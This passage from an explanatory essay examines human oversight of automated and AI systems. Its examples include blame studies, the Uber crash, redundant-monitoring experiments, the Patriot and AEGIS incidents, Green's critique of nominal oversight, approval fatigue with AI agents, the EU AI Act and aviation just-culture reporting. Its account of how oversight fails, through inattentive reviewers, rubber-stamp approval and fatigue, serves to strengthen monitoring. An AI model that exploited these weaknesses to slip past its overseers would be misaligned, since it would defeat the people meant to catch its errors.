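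The operator had the time and authority to brake when the danger arose, but her job was not designed to keep her attention on the road. The investigators noted that long distraction is a typical effect of complacency, and Uber could have expected it in anyone who spends hours watching a car drive itself. It seems reasonable to hold both responsible, the operator for looking at a phone and Uber for not adequately protecting against operators who do.

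### How outsiders judge the person in charge

Members of the public seem to make little allowance for what a supervisor could do. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked 250 people to read one of five descriptions of a crash. In each, the car drove itself successfully for a long time, then suddenly asked the driver to take over, and the driver failed to do so. The driver had been either paying full attention or distracted, briefly or for longer, by using the car's screen or daydreaming.

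On a 100-point scale, participants rated the driver about 56 points more responsible than the manufacturer and 65 points more responsible than the car. They understood that distraction makes it harder to take over, but those who thought the driver less able to prevent the crash did not hold the driver less responsible. They blamed drivers about equally whether their minds had wandered or they had chosen to read the news.

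The question covered legal, moral and causal responsibility as well as the duties of the driver's role, so some participants may have meant only that watching the road was the driver's job, not that the driver deserved punishment. But *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* describes a similar pattern for punishment, in which participants thought the supervisor of an AI system deserved more punishment for its wrongful act if the AI worked under supervision than if it was fully autonomous. Giving someone the title of supervisor can therefore increase the blame they receive without increasing their control.

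AI can also reduce the blame people place on a decision-maker. MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports an experiment on biased decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare. Participants held the decision-maker less responsible if an AI system had contributed, much as they did if a human adviser had. When a person makes the decision, people may treat AI as an adviser who shares the blame, but they may think someone whose whole job is to watch the machine should catch its mistakes.

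Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, compared users' and observers' judgements directly. They had 30 pairs of engineering students do a simulated quality check. One student used the height of a rectangle and help from an alert system to decide whether each item was defective, while the other sat behind and watched. Each pair worked with two alert systems, one about as good as the student at telling defective items from intact ones and the other much better.

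The researchers measured the user's contribution by how far the user's decisions could be predicted from the system's output:

user's contribution = uncertainty about the decision once the output is known ÷ uncertainty about it beforehand

A person's contribution ranges from 0% if they always follow the system to 100% if they ignore it. Someone who rejects half the items and agrees with the system nine times in ten, whether it accepts or rejects an item, contributes about 47%.

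| | System as good as the user | Much better system |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution if the user relies on the system as much as is useful | 69% | 12% |
| Measured contribution | 81% | 49% |
| User's rating of own contribution (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observer's rating of the user's contribution (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Observers noticed less of the difference between the two systems than users did. Users said they had relied much more on the better system, while observers thought users had relied on it only slightly more. Users were also biased. They rated the weaker system's ability below their own, although the two were equal.

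Douer and Meyer warn that managers may hold users responsible for bad outcomes even when the users were right to trust the system. Their experiment supports this only modestly, because nobody had to assign blame for a particular error, and observers and users broadly agreed with the better system in use. *Operator responsibility for outcomes*, by Douer, Redlich and Meyer, provides more direct evidence. It used the same measure in the control room of a dairy factory, where managers considered the operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the calculation justified.

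But the measure is a poor guide to how much blame someone deserves, because it shows only how much they changed the decisions, not whether they checked the outputs. An overseer who carefully checks every output of a system that is always right contributes 0%, the same as one who accepts everything without looking.

### Why individuals still need to answer for something

People tend to check less when nobody can tell who did the checking. This is a drawback of making the whole team responsible, which an organisation might prefer because blaming individuals is so often unfair.

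Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had 46 people monitor an automated process in a simulated chemical plant while doing two other tasks. Those who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same process checked it less than those working alone and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The effect was weaker among people who expected the researchers to track their individual performance and tell them how they did.

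*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports the same result in two further experiments. People who shared the monitoring and expected only the team's result to count found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. People who expected individual feedback worked about as carefully as those working alone, and their teams did find more failures.

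This loss of effort can remove much of the benefit of adding a second person. Suppose one person working alone finds 60% of failures. Two people who work just as hard and miss failures independently will together find 84%. If each instead finds 25% fewer, each finds 45% and the pair finds about 70%. In Cymek's experiments even that smaller advantage did not appear, perhaps because partners tended to miss the same failures. This may also help explain why a second crew member did not reduce errors in W/PANES.

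A machine partner can have a similar effect to a human one. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the rest received boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 pictures but missed five in the last 80. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

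The students with the robot appeared to try as hard as the other group. Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of each board, searched for about the same time, and said they felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suspect that those with the robot paid less attention to what they saw, like the AutoCAMS participants who opened the right readings without taking them in.

The evidence that working with a robot caused this is fairly weak. The difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that a robot partner could make people worse but not better. The students with the robot had also gone through 240 pictures without finding any unmarked defects, while those working alone had found defects throughout. Rare targets alone could therefore explain the result, without any loss of responsibility.

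The experiments with human partners are better evidence that removing individual accountability weakens care. But the participants who worked harder expected feedback, not punishment. Telling people that someone will see how well they personally checked may be enough to keep them careful, and an organisation can do that without blaming anyone for an accident.

### Dividing responsibility by control

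Shared responsibility sometimes means that nobody in particular is responsible. It is more useful when each party answers for what it controls. The developer answers for whether the display reveals errors, the manager for the workload and training, and the overseer for using the time and information provided. If an overseer misses an error after a proper check, the next question is why the check didn't reveal it.

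Organisations control more of this than their operators do. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both can detect, identify and fire at incoming missiles or aircraft, or leave these decisions to people to varying degrees.

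The Army's 2002 guidance for Patriot made automatic engagement the default, partly because ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide, and Army training relied on rote drills rather than practice in judgement. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people in coalition aircraft. In some of the incidents, Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed an attack on a target that the system had misidentified.

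A Patriot operator who confirms a wrong target has made a commission error, but the Army chose the system's default mode and the crew's drills. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot and found fault with its displays, software and operating philosophy. Disciplining the operator would have left the next crew with the same problems.

The Navy gave people a larger role, with several trained sailors able to help identify a target even when AEGIS could do so automatically. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might malfunction. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, which was fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one.

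Kahn and colleagues conclude that people can misread a system under stress even when they have learned to be sceptical of it. This is plausible, but the manual they quote appeared three years after the shootdown, so it can't show how that crew had trained. The comparison covers only a few accidents in very different battles, so it doesn't establish which policy is safer, though it does illustrate how much an organisation decides before an operator sees a target.

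### Oversight on paper

Laws and company policies often require a person to review a system's decisions. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). Green argues that people generally can't do the oversight these policies expect. The rules then create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harmful algorithms, because they can always blame the reviewer for not catching the error.

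Suppose an agency buys a system that is wrong in 10% of cases instead of a more expensive one that is wrong in 5%, because a person will review every decision. If the reviewer catches 40% of the errors, 6% of the final decisions will still be wrong, compared with 5% if the agency had bought the better system and reviewed nothing. The reviewer will be blamed for the remaining errors despite having prevented many others.

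Human review has some value even in this example, where it removes four errors in every 100 decisions, and the agency could have used both the better system and the reviewer. The harm comes from assuming that review works without measuring it. Green therefore proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit both to public review. This puts the burden of proof on the institution before anyone has made an error.

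*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) extends the criticism to newer AI systems. It uses the term "fictional human oversight" and warns that organisations can keep a reviewer in the process while losing the ability to scrutinise what the system recommends. This happens when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. In an interview summarised by the Ford School in *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green also notes that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

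Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users. An AI agent carrying out a task in many steps may repeatedly ask its user for permission. To answer responsibly, the user has to understand the agent's plan, remember what it has done and foresee what the next step might cause, often from long records that appear faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the paper calls approval fatigue.

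Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers build in pauses at important decisions and help users catch up on what the agent is doing. Organisations that use agents should rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue and give them work that preserves their skills. Both 2026 papers argue from earlier research rather than new experiments, so they don't show how common nominal oversight is. But an organisation can check its own records for it. If reviewers approve long documents within seconds, or need a manager's permission to reject anything, their approval is very weak evidence of the output's quality.

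### What European law asks

The European Union's AI Act places most of the duty on organisations. Its human oversight rules cover high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it.

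Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

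Together, the two articles cover information, skill and authority. Neither explicitly mentions time, although "support" could be read to include it. The requirement about automation bias may achieve little if organisations meet it with just a warning, because explaining the bias to the students in W/PANES did not help them notice what the aid had missed. Neither article tells deployers to measure how many errors their overseers catch, although measuring this would do much to answer Green.

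When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Cymek's results suggest that this will work much better if each person expects feedback on their own checks. If each assumes the other will look carefully, they could meet the legal requirement but provide little more protection than one person would.

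### Reporting errors without fear of punishment

Aviation has a way to learn from people's mistakes while still holding them to account. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems, including their own errors, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the FAA, which regulates aviation, and removes names before sharing what it learns.

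A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, though the FAA may still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. European aviation law follows a similar principle, known as just culture. It protects staff whose mistakes are reasonable given their training and experience, but not those who are grossly negligent or break rules wilfully.

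Accident investigations also separate learning from punishment. The NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This lets investigators say that an operator was distracted and ask why the company had no protection against distraction.

An organisation that uses AI could adopt the same division. Overseers who realise they approved a wrong output would have to report it promptly and explain what they had checked, but the organisation would not punish them for an honest mistake. Hiding the error or routinely approving outputs without reading them would still be misconduct. The organisation would learn about errors it might otherwise miss, and could use them in failure training or as models for planted failures.

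Voluntary reports can miss errors caused by automation bias, because people can report only the errors they notice, and an overseer who trusted a wrong output may never find out it was wrong. A small number of reports could mean the system is reliable, staff are afraid to speak, or nobody is checking. To tell these apart, the organisation also needs to examine a random sample of approved outputs, including those from overseers who have reported nothing.
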